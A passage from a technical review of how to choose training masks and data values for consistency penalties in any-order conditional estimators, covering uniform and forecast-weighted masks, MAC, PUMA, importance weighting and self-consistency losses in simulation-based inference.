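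They call uniform values a "bad choice" for real data if the user cares about realistic inputs. Nearly every image made of uniformly random colours is noise, so the model would train mostly on images that nobody will ask about. They recommend choosing values to suit the purpose. Values from the data are enough for judging the probability of realistic examples. For generating new examples, they mix data with the model's own samples, as they did for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the model generates an image by building on partial images it has already produced.

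This advice seems to come from experience, since the appendix reports no experiment on real data that varies only the values. The reason they give, that networks are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, is plausible. Two of their other experiments test it, though only on inputs closer to the training data than random noise is. A marginal network trained on 250-character texts had a correlation of 0.944 on 300-character texts, almost the same as at the training length, although its absolute errors grew. Another, trained on drug-like molecules, was given pairs of one drug and one light-sensing molecule, both from specialized collections outside its training data, and had to pick the drug. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the any-order model.

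Using data values also weakens the guarantee that uniform masks provide. Training can draw every mask, but it never checks values that don't occur in the data or in the model's samples. Even a penalty of exactly zero would therefore prove coherence only at the values that training can draw.

### Masks in other models

Most other models that answer arbitrary queries have no consistency penalty and use masks only in the data loss. Their masks show which queries the designers considered worth training on, but not how well a consistency penalty would work with the same masks.

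Uniform sampling remains common in recent work. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) draws a uniform hiding rate for each training example, and *Order-Agnostic Autoregressive Modelling with Missing Data* (2026) uses uniform orderings. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) describes the same approach in LLaDA, a language model that fills in hidden words. LLaDA's training draws a rate between 0 and 1 and hides each word with that probability. *dUltra* (2025) explains that, under mild conditions, the loss for such language models is equivalent to the loss averaged over uniformly random orderings.

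Other designs limit or adjust the uniform choice. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) first hid each climate variable with a fixed probability, then settled on hiding a uniformly chosen number of variables from 0 to 20, so queries with more than 20 hidden variables get no training. *Triplet-Block Diffusion RWKV* (2026) trains a language model that writes text in blocks. It draws a uniform hiding rate for each block but hides the entire block 10% of the time, because every block starts out fully hidden when the model generates text.

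Strauss and Oliva kept size-first masks for tables, but for handwritten digits they mixed coin-toss masks with masks that hide half the image, a rectangle, or a square. These shapes alone would not cover most of the masks that arise during prediction. The network fills in a hidden square one pixel at a time, and each predicted pixel becomes a known one, so most of the masks are partly filled squares. Strauss and Oliva therefore combined each mask with a second, random one during training to help imitate these intermediate masks. Uniform orderings include them automatically.

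*Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning* (Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov, 2018) leaves the mask distribution to the user, but advises giving every mask some probability unless the model will answer only specific kinds of query. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier model, the Amortized Conditioning Engine, always trains with at least one known value. That model therefore never learns to answer queries with nothing given.

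### What full support buys

Full support means that every mask has a positive probability. Without it, an estimator can miss how variables depend on each other. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins, and C is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Every query with at most one known variable has the answer 0.5, just as it would if all three coins were independent. An estimator therefore can't learn how C depends on A and B unless its training includes masks with two known variables. *LimiX* (2025), a paper on a model for tabular data, argues more generally that learning only some of the conditionals may not be enough to recover the joint distribution, and uses this argument to justify random masks.

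Uniform sampling doesn't require predicting what users will ask. Because the distribution never changes, the average penalty measures the same thing throughout training, so a drop reflects a change in the network rather than in the queries being checked.

Gautam and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of mask distributions. They built a medical network of 24 yes-or-no variables (risk factors, diseases and symptoms), small enough that they could compute the right answers exactly. They trained estimators with different masks and measured the errors in predicted disease probabilities. One scheme revealed only variables closely connected to a randomly chosen disease. The estimator trained this way did well on evidence of that kind, but on arbitrary evidence its errors grew with the amount of evidence, because it had never trained on some of those masks.

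Size-first masks gave the best results after 200 million training samples, but after more than 100 billion, the schemes with full support, including size-first and coin-toss masks, were hard to tell apart. The shorter run is the better guide to large problems, since it covered less than 0.1% of the 282 billion partial assignments. But its result comes from one small artificial network, and on a real dataset with eight variables, size-first masks had no considerable advantage over coin tosses.

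### Where uniform sampling wastes effort

Size-first sampling repeats the smallest masks far more often than necessary. With 100 variables, 1% of all draws have no known variables, so a run of 0.8 billion records would repeat the same unconditional queries about eight million times. Shih and colleagues argue that training on masks with one known variable does little for generalization, because N variables give only N such masks and exponentially many larger ones.

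Large masks can have the opposite problem of coming up too seldom. *Stop Training for the Worst* (2026) constructs a problem in which one variable can be predicted only when d others are all known, and every other mask is uninformative. If training hides each variable with a fixed probability u, the informative mask has probability u(1 − u)^d. With d = 20 and u = 0.5, that is one draw in about two million. Drawing u uniformly raises the probability to 1/((d + 1)(d + 2)), or one in 462. This is a large improvement, but on average 461 of every 462 draws still provide no information about that variable.

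Some queries are also too hard to be worth training on. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) gives examples of simple distributions in which predicting variables in a natural order is computationally easy, but many of the queries from random orderings are intractable. It finds a similar gap in difficulty for text. If users never ask those intractable queries, uniform sampling wastes training time on them.

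Evidence is mixed on how much this reduces accuracy. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a review of methods for inferring a simulator's settings from its output, cites results in which training on that one task was no better than learning the whole joint distribution. Nautival and colleagues found otherwise on two large problems. They trained Simformer, an existing model, once on a mixture in which this task made up 20% of the examples and once on this task alone. Training on the task alone reduced the error by 25% when restoring blurred images and by 32% when inferring water depth from waves. Uniform sampling would be even further from this specialized training, because the problems have 1,568 and 20,300 variables and it would almost never draw the exact mask for the task.

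Their own model uses a hand-set mixture of masks, 20% of which assign roles to variables at random. On a predator-and-prey simulation, removing these random masks gave the most accurate answers to the two main queries but left most other combinations of known and unknown variables untrained.

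## Weighting toward the variable subsets that will be asked about

A designer who can forecast users' queries can weight the penalty toward the masks those queries will use, rather than training evenly over all masks. For example, if patients at a clinic nearly always arrive with a blood count, and the doctors nearly always ask about the same ten diseases, most masks will never come up there. The designer chooses which values to pair with the masks separately.

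### Importance weighting

Let p be the forecast distribution of the checks that will be made in use. The simplest way to minimize the expected penalty under p is to draw the training checks from p. If they come from another distribution q, perhaps because the training code already draws uniform masks, the designer can multiply each squared residual r² by an importance weight, w(c) = p(c)/q(c), the ratio whose maximum is R. The weighted penalty, E_q[w · r²], equals E_p[r²] as long as q can draw every check that p can.

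Resampling gives nearly the same result without weights in the loss. The designer draws a large pool of checks from q, computes w for each, and keeps a few, chosen with probability proportional to w. A large pool adds little computation because w depends only on the check, so the network runs only on the checks the designer keeps.

Unequal weights make the average noisier. The effective sample size is the number of direct draws from p that would estimate the average as accurately as n weighted draws from q. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) derives the two usual approximations. One is n/(1 + Var(w)), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights under q. The other, computed from a sample, is 1/Σw̄², where w̄ is a weight divided by the sum of the weights.

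If a class of queries again makes up 10% of use but only 0.1% of the draws, its checks get a weight of 100 and all others get about 0.9, so 1,000 draws are worth only about 92 equally weighted ones. In a typical batch of 1,000, the single check from the class carries a tenth of the total weight. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) mentions a stricter measure, 1 divided by the largest normalized weight. This measure gives 10 for the batch.

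The measured version can be badly wrong. About 37% of such batches contain no check from the class, so all the weights are equal and the second formula gives its maximum, 1,000, even though the batch has no information about a tenth of use. Elvira and colleagues point out that resampling causes a similar problem. The kept items all have equal weight, so the formula returns its maximum even if they are copies of one another.

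They also object that the formula leaves out the quantity being averaged. If most of the squared residual lies in one class, drawing that class more often than p does can give a more accurate estimate than drawing from p. The ideal q for estimating the penalty would be proportional to p(c) · r(c)², but finding it requires knowing the residuals in advance.

For masks, the weights are often too extreme to use. Suppose we use size-first masks over 100 variables and forecast that users always know exactly five values. Then 99 of every 100 uniform draws get a weight of zero. Drawing directly from p avoids that waste, so weights make most sense when direct draws are impossible or when the forecast changes after the checks are collected.

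### Corrected and uncorrected sampling

Sampling some queries more often than others changes the training objective unless the losses are reweighted to correct for it, in which case only the noise changes. The change in objective matters when the network cannot satisfy every check.

Suppose a small network has residuals t and 1 − t on two checks, and training can change only t. If the sampler draws both checks equally often, the average squared residual is lowest at t = 0.5, where both residuals are 0.5. If it draws the first check nine times as often as the second, training minimizes 0.9t² + 0.1(1 − t)², which gives t = 0.1 and residuals of 0.1 and 0.9. Drawing the checks equally often but weighting their penalties by 1.8 and 0.2 gives the same residuals, with noisier training steps. Under nine-to-one sampling, dividing each penalty by the probability of drawing its check would return both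 residuals to 0.5.

If the network could satisfy both checks, all of these procedures would have the same solution. *Stop Training for the Worst* proves that, for the data loss, changing how often each mask comes up also leaves the ideal predictions unchanged, as long as the choice of mask never depends on the hidden values. If training instead hid a test result mainly when it was positive, the network would learn that hidden results tend to be positive. A consistency penalty doesn't need this condition, because a residual compares the network's answers only with one another.

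### Which conditionals the queries use

Shih and colleagues work out in detail how to turn a forecast of queries into training masks. Their likelihood method, MAC (mask-tuned arbitrary conditional model), changes the masks in the data loss and adds no consistency penalty. It is useful to a designer of penalties because it shows which conditionals matter to which queries.

The method starts from a lattice whose points are the subsets of variables and whose edges are one-variable conditionals. For three variables, this is the cube described earlier. To compute the probability of a set of values, the user starts at the corresponding subset and removes one variable at a time until none remain, multiplying the conditionals along the way. An ordinary any-order model permits every route, but MAC always removes the highest-numbered remaining variable, so each subset has only one route.

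| Query | Conditionals multiplied under MAC |
|---|---|
| p(x1) | p(x1) |
| p(x2) | p(x2) |
| p(x3) | p(x3) |
| p(x1, x2) | p(x1), p(x2 given x1) |
| p(x1, x3) | p(x1), p(x3 given x1) |
| p(x2, x3) | p(x2), p(x3 given x2) |
| p(x1, x2, x3) | p(x1), p(x2 given x1), p(x3 given x1 and x2) |

If the seven queries are equally likely, answering each of them once takes 12 evaluations. Four are of p(x1), two are of p(x2), two are of p(x2 given x1), and the remaining four are of four different conditionals. These evaluations use only 7 of the 12 possible conditionals. With 20 variables, the share falls to a tenth, or about 1.05 million of 10.5 million.

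Dividing these counts by their total gives the training distribution that MAC is meant to use, so p(x1) should get a third of the training. The published sampling code instead draws a query and then a single step from its route, so a long query gets no more training than a short one, although it uses more conditionals. In the example, p(x1) still gets a third of the draws, but p(x3 given x1 and x2) gets 4.8% instead of 8.3%. Shih and colleagues' simulated frequencies for 12 variables match the code rather than the formula.

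They acknowledge another small mismatch. For speed, the network predicts all the hidden variables at once, so each draw also trains neighbouring conditionals that no route uses. For example, when x2 alone is visible, the network learns p(x1 given x2) as well as p(x3 given x2). But the highest-numbered variable, here x3, is never visible during training, so the four conditionals with x3 among the known values get no direct training.

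### What trimming does to coherence

MAC's lattice connects eight corners with seven edges, so it is a tree and has no loops. It therefore contains no swap checks, which are loops of four edges. The rule allows only one ordering for each marginal probability, so different orderings cannot give it different values.

The answers can still contradict each other through the sum rule. Suppose all three variables are yes-or-no, and the network gives these probabilities for "yes":

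- Q(x1) = 0.5
- Q(x2 given x1) = 0.8
- Q(x3 given x1 and x2) = 0.9
- Q(x3 given x1 and not x2) = 0.5
- Q(x3 given x1) = 0.7

MAC computes p(x1, x3) as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Adding the two cases for x2 gives (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. The network therefore gives a higher probability to all three events (0.36) than to the first and third alone (0.35). Dividing 0.36 by 0.35 to get the probability of x2 given x1 and x3 yields 1.03. Shih and colleagues warn that such ratios can exceed one. Predicting x2 directly avoids impossible values but relies on a conditional that the trimmed training omitted.

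For three yes-or-no variables, the full set of 12 conditionals has 27 free parameters, MAC's seven have 13, and a joint distribution has 7. Any parameters beyond those 7 leave room for the conditionals to conflict, and trimming the full set to MAC's removes 14 of the 20 extra ones. A consistency penalty for a model like this would need sum-rule checks instead of swap checks. The computation for sum-rule checks grows quickly with the number of variables left out, because each check sums over every combination of the missing values.

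### How much the gains amount to

On Text8, after equal training, MAC needed 1.40 bits per character for complete texts, compared with 1.48 for ARDM, an any-order model trained on uniform orderings. Over a 250-character text, the difference adds up to 20 bits, or a factor of about a million in probability. For texts with characters missing, MAC needed 1.09 bits per character and ARDM 1.12. The original ARDM result on complete texts was 1.43, after more than four times as many passes through the data.

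Gains on images were smaller. On CIFAR-10, MAC used 2.81 bits per colour value for whole images and 1.81 for partial ones, compared with 2.86 and 1.84 for ARDM. Longer training helped more than better masks on this dataset, since the original ARDM had reached 2.69 with two and a half times as many passes. On ImageNet32, MAC reduced the figure from 3.60 to 3.58 for whole images and from 2.10 to 2.08 for partial ones.

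For tables of continuous values, Shih and colleagues took Strauss and Oliva's model and changed only the masks. MAC matched or beat the original in all 15 comparisons of marginal likelihood. Conditional likelihood, which is closer to what a doctor needs, gave mixed results:

| Dataset | Original masks (average log-likelihood, higher is better) | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| POWER (6 variables) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
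| GAS (8 variables) | 9.64 | 9.77 |
| HEPMASS (21 variables) | −3.86 | −3.05 |
| MINIBOONE (43 variables) | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| BSDS (63 variables) | 86.70 | 86.05 |

The two losses are on the datasets with the most variables. Shih and colleagues do not explain them and ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. The losses may also arise because conditional queries depend more on the conditionals that trimming neglects.

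An ablation on Text8 tested MAC's two ideas separately. Trimming the conditionals without weighting them helped slightly, as did weighting them while removing variables in random order. Doing both helped more. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the network less to learn, and a penalty that only reweights its checks would not provide that benefit. *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (Guo and Ermon, 2025) applied the same trimming to a language model and found that it made the generated text more varied at about the same quality.

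### Why the weights moved back toward larger masks

MAC's routes all end at the empty set, so they often pass through small masks. With 12 variables and query sizes drawn uniformly, the mask in which only x1 is visible gets 7.6% of the training. This accurately reflects use, but Shih and colleagues expected such small masks to do little for generalization.

They therefore multiplied each mask's probability by one plus its number of visible variables. They did this by resampling, for example by drawing 100 times as many masks as they needed and keeping a weighted selection. They did not correct the loss for this change, because they wanted to train on a different distribution from the forecast. The mask with only x1 visible fell to 4.1% of the total, and the mask with the first 11 variables visible rose from 0.7% to 2.1%.

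Entropy measures how widely each distribution spreads. Its exponential is the number of equally likely masks that would be just as varied.

| Distribution of masks, 12 variables | Entropy | Equivalent number of masks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries themselves | 7.21 | about 1,350 |
| Steps, removing variables in random order | 5.74 | about 310 |
| Steps under MAC's rule | 4.44 | about 85 |
| MAC's rule, shifted toward larger masks | 5.51 | about 250 |

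Low entropy was originally a goal, because a network trained repeatedly on the same masks can learn them better. But the best Text8 result came from the shifted distribution, which loses most of the concentration that MAC's rule had gained over random removal. The same shift also helped when variables were removed in random order. How often queries use a conditional is therefore an imperfect guide to how much training it should get. Da Silva and colleagues found something similar for the harm that a residual can do.

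### Matching the masks met in decoding

Masked diffusion language models such as LLaDA have a similar problem. They are trained on randomly masked words, but when generating text they typically fill in the words they are most confident about first, so the remaining masks follow a pattern. *MDPO* (2025) calls this mismatch a "training-inference divide" and tries to close it with reinforcement learning that rewards good intermediate drafts.

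Other methods change the masks. *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concerns models that generate text in blocks from left to right. Random masks hide some earlier text that the model would already have generated and reveal some later text that would not yet be available. They also spread the loss over the whole answer, although the model fills in only one block at a time. *WeDLM* (2025) trains with clean text before each block for the same reason.

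*Stop Training for the Worst* proposes a more general method, progressive unmasking, or PUMA:

1. Take a training text and hide all of it, apart from any prompt.
2. Run the network and train it to predict the hidden words.
3. Find the positions where its predictions are most confident, and reveal the true words there.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no words are hidden, then take a new text.

If the network's predictions were perfect and it filled in one word at a time, masks produced this way would have exactly the same distribution as those it encounters when generating text. The order in which the final model will fill in words is unknown at the start, so training uses the current model's order. On Sudoku puzzles, the order in which the network filled the cells came close to its final pattern early in training.

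A model with 125 million parameters needed up to 2.3 times fewer training steps with PUMA than with random masks to reach a given accuracy on school mathematics problems. Each step was about 10% slower, so training was up to about 2.1 times faster overall. Final accuracy was 39.1% with PUMA and 33.6% with random masks. The advantage persisted when the model generated text in other ways, such as revealing more words at a time or using a different measure of confidence. The PUMA model was slightly worse on random masks, where a bound on its average loss was 0.06 instead of 0.05. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter coding model with PUMA improved even this bound.

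### When the forecast is wrong

The main objection is that the forecast may not hold. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) trained small networks on five reasoning tasks, some with random masks and others with PUMA, then had both groups fill in the position with the most confident prediction first.

| Task | Correct with random masks | Correct with PUMA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-digit additions | 100% | 99.9% |
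| Additions in which a carry passes through at least 28 columns | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells | 93.0% | 67.5% |
| Nested arithmetic expressions, five levels deep | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Reaching a target number from four given numbers | 53.0% | 31.7% |
| Sudoku, share of blank cells | 62.9% | 75.3% |

PUMA's forecast was right about the decoding rule, since training and testing used the same one, but wrong about the examples. A column passes a carry along unchanged only when its two digits add up to nine, so the chance that 28 given columns in a row all do so is one in 10^28. Masks that suited ordinary sums left the network unprepared for sums that almost never occur by chance. A forecast can be accurate on average and still give too little weight to the queries that matter most, like those about the rare and fatal disease in the doctor's case.

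PUMA's forecast also came from the model itself, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. The digit just above a long run of nines depends on a carry from far to the right. The PUMA-trained network filled in that digit before any digit of the run in 32.9% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the network trained on random masks. In all 751 of those cases, it guessed the carry from nearby digits, and 310 of the answers were wrong. When Kim and No had the same network fill in the digits from right to left, it solved every test, so it had learned the necessary conditionals. On the task of reaching a target number, none of the orders they tried repaired the damage.

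A consistency penalty weighted toward a clinic's past queries would not have this second problem, because doctors don't choose their questions based on how easy they are for the network. It would still have the first problem, and the clinic's queries could also change, for example with a new test or a new kind of patient.

Guo and Ermon's language model shows how much the weighting can matter. The original version was trained with less than 20% of each text hidden. They fine-tuned a second version to fill in texts with 90–99% hidden, then tested both on five-sentence stories with sentences missing, scoring the words shared with the true text. The original scored higher when one sentence was missing (14.4 versus 13.1) but lower when three were missing (7.7 versus 18.0). If users asked only these two kinds of question and the goal were the highest average score, the original would be the better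 choice only when more than 89% of requests had a single missing sentence.

### Mixing in uniform draws

The usual remedy is to draw a fraction β of the training masks uniformly and the rest from the forecast. By the density-ratio bound, if the forecast is right, the penalty in use is at most 1/(1 − β) times the training penalty. If the forecast is wrong, the bound is at most 1/β times what uniform training alone would give. With β = 0.2, these factors are 1.25 and 5. For users who know five random values out of 100, R would be at most 500, compared with 100 under size-first training. It would be infinite when training only on a forecast that left those queries out.

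Mixing also bounds the importance weights needed to correct the mixture back to the forecast. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − β), so with β = 0.2 the effective sample size is at least about 80% of the actual one.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Adaptive Block Diffusion* (Jain, 2026), which compares language models trained on blocks of one size with a model trained on a mixture of sizes from 1 to 128 words or word pieces. Half of the blocks drawn for the mixture had size 1 and only about 0.4% had size 128, although the model had first trained on full-length texts. The scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for each word, so lower is better.

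| Training blocks | Tested on blocks of 1 | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 16 | Blocks of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 only | 106.6 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 31.9 |
| 4 only | 28.1 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 38.6 |
| 16 only | 33.1 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
| Mixture | 24.8 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 33.7 |

The mixture did better than the specialist on blocks of 4, slightly worse on blocks of 16 and about 6% worse on blocks of 128. The model trained only on blocks of 128 was more than four times worse than the mixture on blocks of 1. On a second dataset, the mixture was within 0.3 points of the specialists on blocks of 4 and 16, but 2.5 points behind on blocks of 1,024.

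Jain also states a theorem that a model trained on any mixture is optimal at every block size the mixture includes. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that a single setting of the weights can be best at every size at once. Jain's comparison of mixtures shows that real networks fall short of this. A mixture favouring small blocks gave the best results on blocks of 1, equal shares did best on blocks of 128, and a third mixture fell in between. Including a kind of query in training prevents the worst failures, but its share of the training still affects how well the network handles it.

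Uniform draws protect broad classes of queries much better than particular masks. With 100 variables, β = 0.2 and size-first sampling, each mask size gets at least 0.2% of the draws, or about 1.6 million in a run of 0.8 billion records. But a particular mask with 50 known variables has almost no chance of appearing among the uniform draws. If the forecast misses that mask, the uniform draws help only to the extent that training on other masks generalizes to it.

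## Penalizing inconsistency at the data values met in use

A training run with the right masks can still penalize inconsistency at the wrong data values. The clearest evidence on the choice of values comes from simulation-based inference, where the mask never changes. The network takes observations, x, and returns the posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, θ, of a scientific model. The training data come from a simulator, which draws θ from a prior distribution and then generates x from θ.

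Real observations may look unlike anything the simulator generates. A trained network's estimate can then deviate from the posterior that Bayes' theorem implies, according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of inference. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard method, avoids this by computing the posterior separately for each set of observations, but each answer takes much longer.

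### The self-consistency loss

The loss of Schmitt and colleagues, introduced earlier, penalizes variation in the ratio of prior times likelihood to posterior. The likelihood is the probability of x given θ, and the constant value that the ratio should have is the marginal likelihood, p(x). With the network's estimate, Q(θ | x), in place of the true posterior, the loss for one set of observations is

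C(x) = Var[ ln p(θ) + ln p(x | θ) − ln Q(θ | x) ], with θ drawn from π.

Here π is the proposal distribution, which supplies the parameter values to compare.

For example, let θ be the stage of a patient's disease and x a particular test result.

| Stage | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | True posterior | Network's estimate | Product ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
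| Mild | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.250 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.389 |

The products add up to 0.25, the marginal likelihood, and dividing each one by the true posterior gives 0.25 in every row. Dividing by the network's estimates instead gives three different numbers, with logarithms of −2.08, −1.39 and −0.94. The variance of these logarithms is 0.22 if the proposal gives all stages equal weight. Each row is a swap check between θ and x without p(x), which cancels when two rows are compared.

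If all three ratios equalled some number A, each estimate would be its product divided by A. Because the estimates sum to one, A would be 0.25, and the estimates would match the true posterior. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general. A loss of zero therefore means the answers are correct under the model, whereas passing ordinary swap checks shows only that an estimator's answers are consistent with one another. The guarantee is stronger here because the prior and the likelihood are exact formulas, so training can change only the posterior estimates.

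The self-consistency loss doesn't use the true θ, so a hospital could compute it for a real patient whose disease stage nobody knows. The data loss needs the true θ because it scores the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so it can use only simulated cases. Mishra and colleagues combine the two, computing the data loss on simulated pairs and the self-consistency loss on unlabeled observations. They also prove that the choice of observations doesn't affect the ideal solution, since the true posterior minimizes both losses. As with masks, the proof doesn't show which observations help a real network most.

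"True" here means true under the assumed model. If the likelihood formula describes the medical test incorrectly, the network will learn the posterior that follows from the wrong formula, just as MCMC would sample from it.

### Which parameter values to compare

The designer has to choose both the observations to penalize and the proposal to use for each one. A proposal that is too narrow leaves part of the posterior unchecked. If the proposal in the example draws only "none" and "mild", the estimates 0.40, 0.48 and 0.12 incur no penalty because the first two ratios are both 0.125, even though the third estimate, for severe disease, should be 0.56. The guarantee of Mishra and colleagues requires a proposal that covers every θ possible under the true posterior.

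If the proposal is too wide, most comparisons fall on values of θ that the posterior practically rules out. Suppose the true posterior is a normal distribution, and the network's estimate has the right centre but is 10% too wide. The loss is about 0.02 if the proposal is the estimate itself, but about 150 if the proposal is ten times as wide as the true posterior. Almost all of that larger loss comes from the far tails, where even large errors in log probability can have little effect on the answer. Schmitt and colleagues warn that a limited number of samples can give a poor estimate of the loss when the proposal is much wider than the posterior.

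Both groups use the network's current estimate as the proposal because they expect the largest deviations where the estimate puts most of its probability. Schmitt and colleagues say this proposal is "spectacularly bad" early in training, so they switch on the penalty later.

This choice can also hide a mistake. If the network gives severe disease a probability of 1%, a sample of 16 draws will miss that stage about 85% of the time. When the sample misses it and the ratios for the other two stages agree, the measured loss is zero. The data loss discourages such mistakes on simulated cases, but it may have little effect on real observations that look different from the simulated ones.

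### Penalties on simulated observations

Schmitt and colleagues applied the penalty to the same simulated observations as the data loss. They wanted to extract more information from each simulation because some simulators are slow. They measured error mainly by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is near zero when both come from the same distribution.

One test was "two moons", a standard problem whose posterior has two crescents. With the penalty, a network trained on 512 simulations was as accurate as one trained on 4,096 without it. The penalty also made estimates of the marginal likelihood agree much better across values of θ. With 4,096 simulations, the 95% interval of the log marginal likelihood narrowed from 10.21 to 1.14.

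In another test, the network had to locate a hidden signal source from 30 noisy readings. With 1,024 simulations, the penalty reduced the MMD from 0.39 to between 0.27 and 0.32, depending on how many parameter values it compared for each observation. Comparing 500 values was no better than comparing 5 or 10. The number of comparisons mattered more for a time series of 160 values, where the MMD was 0.88 without the penalty, 0.78 with 5 comparisons and 0.54 with 100.

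The test cases for these error scores came from the same simulators as the training data. The results therefore show that the penalty reduces the number of simulations needed within the simulated range, but not whether it helps outside that range.

### Penalties outside the simulated range

Mishra and colleagues tested this first on a problem with an exact solution. The simulator draws ten unknown means from a standard normal prior and adds noise with the same standard deviation, so each simulated reading is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The data loss used 1,024 simulated pairs, and the penalty used 32 unlabeled observations centred on 3 in every dimension. The test observations were centred on values from 0 to 11.

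Without the penalty, the network failed from 2 onward, giving posteriors with almost no width, whereas with it the posteriors were nearly exact even at 11. Even four unlabeled observations clearly improved the results. With 100 unknown means instead of ten, the penalty still reduced the error considerably, but the answers were no longer nearly exact. The unlabeled observations also had to differ somewhat from the simulations. Centring them on 1 or more gave accurate answers at large values, but centring them on 0 did not.

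Extrapolation is easier in this problem than in most scientific models, because the true posterior mean is always half the observed value and the posterior width never changes. A network that has learned this rule for observed values around 3 can apply it at 11.

Mishra and colleagues compared the penalty with three other methods for handling unfamiliar data, NPE-MMD, NPE-DANN and NNPE, on a version with two unknown means. All three failed, and their errors grew with distance from the training data. NPE-MMD and NPE-DANN make the network's internal summaries of real data resemble those of simulated data. This in effect changes the observation, so the result is no longer the posterior for the original observation.

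A harder test used the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, which has seven parameters and produces a voltage trace of 200 points. The penalty reduced the prediction error on almost all of 1,000 unfamiliar traces. However, the test stayed mostly within the range where the penalty had been applied. The unlabeled traces came from parameters with twice the standard deviation used in the simulations, and the test parameters were centred only one of these larger standard deviations from the middle.

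The most useful comparison for choosing values uses a model of air travel, which predicts yearly changes in the number of passengers flying from each of 15 European countries to the United States. Liu and colleagues had advised choosing values to suit the purpose, but reported no test on real data that varied only the values. Mishra and colleagues come close to such a test by applying the penalty either to 32 simulated observations or to the 15 real countries, after 40,960 simulations in each case. The table compares the results with MCMC by average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

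| Parameter | No penalty | Penalty on simulated data | Penalty on real countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline change | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.010 |
| Effect of the previous change | 0.088 | 0.133 | 0.018 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.113 | 0.278 | 0.018 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.110 | 0.240 | 0.017 |
| Size of the noise (log) | 0.227 | 0.459 | 0.016 |

Penalizing inconsistency on the real countries' data reduced the error by 80–93%, while penalizing it on simulated data increased the error for four of the five parameters. Without a penalty, increasing the number of simulations from 1,024 to 40,960 reduced the error by only 7–45%.

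These errors are for the same countries that the penalty used. They fairly measure success for someone interested only in those countries, because training did not use the right answers. But that person could simply run MCMC on each country, since MCMC needs the same prior and likelihood formulas as the penalty. The network's advantage is speed on later observations, so its accuracy on those matters most.

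### When the likelihood is also learned

Many simulators can generate data but have no formula for its probability. The network must then learn the likelihood as well, and the guarantee no longer holds. Mishra and colleagues give a degenerate solution in which the estimated posterior always equals the prior and the estimated likelihood is the same for every θ. In the disease example, the network would output 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the test result. The self-consistency loss would be zero, so the data loss has to rule this solution out.

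The penalty can still help within the simulated range when the likelihood is learned, as it was in the two-moons and time-series experiments. Schmitt and colleagues also tried a deliberately weak likelihood network on a model of gene activity and saw no substantial loss of posterior accuracy.

Results outside the range are mixed. In the problem with ten unknown means, the penalty still helped, but the errors were larger than with the exact likelihood, especially in the width of the posterior. Mishra and colleagues trained a network to sharpen blurred images of the digit 0, using 12,000 simulated pairs and 400 unlabeled images. They report no error scores, but the penalty gave visibly smoother and more faithful reconstructions on 580 other images.

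Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, found less benefit. They estimated marginal likelihoods, which scientists use to choose between competing models. One dataset recorded how quickly and accurately 17 people told words from non-words. With the exact likelihood and the penalty applied to all 17 people's data, the estimates almost matched those from a slow reference method. With a learned likelihood, the penalty did not improve the estimates, even though it changed only the posterior network and so could not make the likelihood less accurate.

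They suggest the likelihood network has to be accurate near the true posterior. For an unusual observation, the true posterior may lie where the simulator rarely draws parameters, so the likelihood network is extrapolating too. In one of their artificial problems, training the likelihood network on a wider range of parameters made the penalty more useful. They also propose repeatedly running the simulator at parameters drawn from the current posterior and retraining the likelihood network on the results, but leave this for future work.

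A general conditional estimator usually learns all of its answers, so it is closer to the case with a learned likelihood. The near-exact results with known formulas are therefore weak evidence that penalizing inconsistency on real patients' records would make a doctor's network equally accurate.

### Observations that arrive in sequence

Real observations often arrive over time. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, first trained networks on simulations, then dropped the data loss and minimized only the self-consistency loss on one dataset after another. At each step, the query distribution gave earlier datasets zero probability, so nothing kept the network accurate on them.

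In the first experiment, the network estimated the parameters of a linear regression on one simulated dataset and then on nine real ones, about subjects such as house prices, fuel efficiency and the strength of concrete. By the end, it had forgotten so much that it was less accurate than before the first real dataset. The experiment did not include a version that kept the data loss, so dropping that loss may explain part of the decline.

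They tried two remedies:

- Episodic replay stores some earlier observations and penalizes them together with the new ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation stores no observations. It adds a cost for changing each network weight, proportional to (w − w*)², where w* is the weight's value after an earlier dataset. The cost is higher for weights to which the earlier loss was more sensitive.

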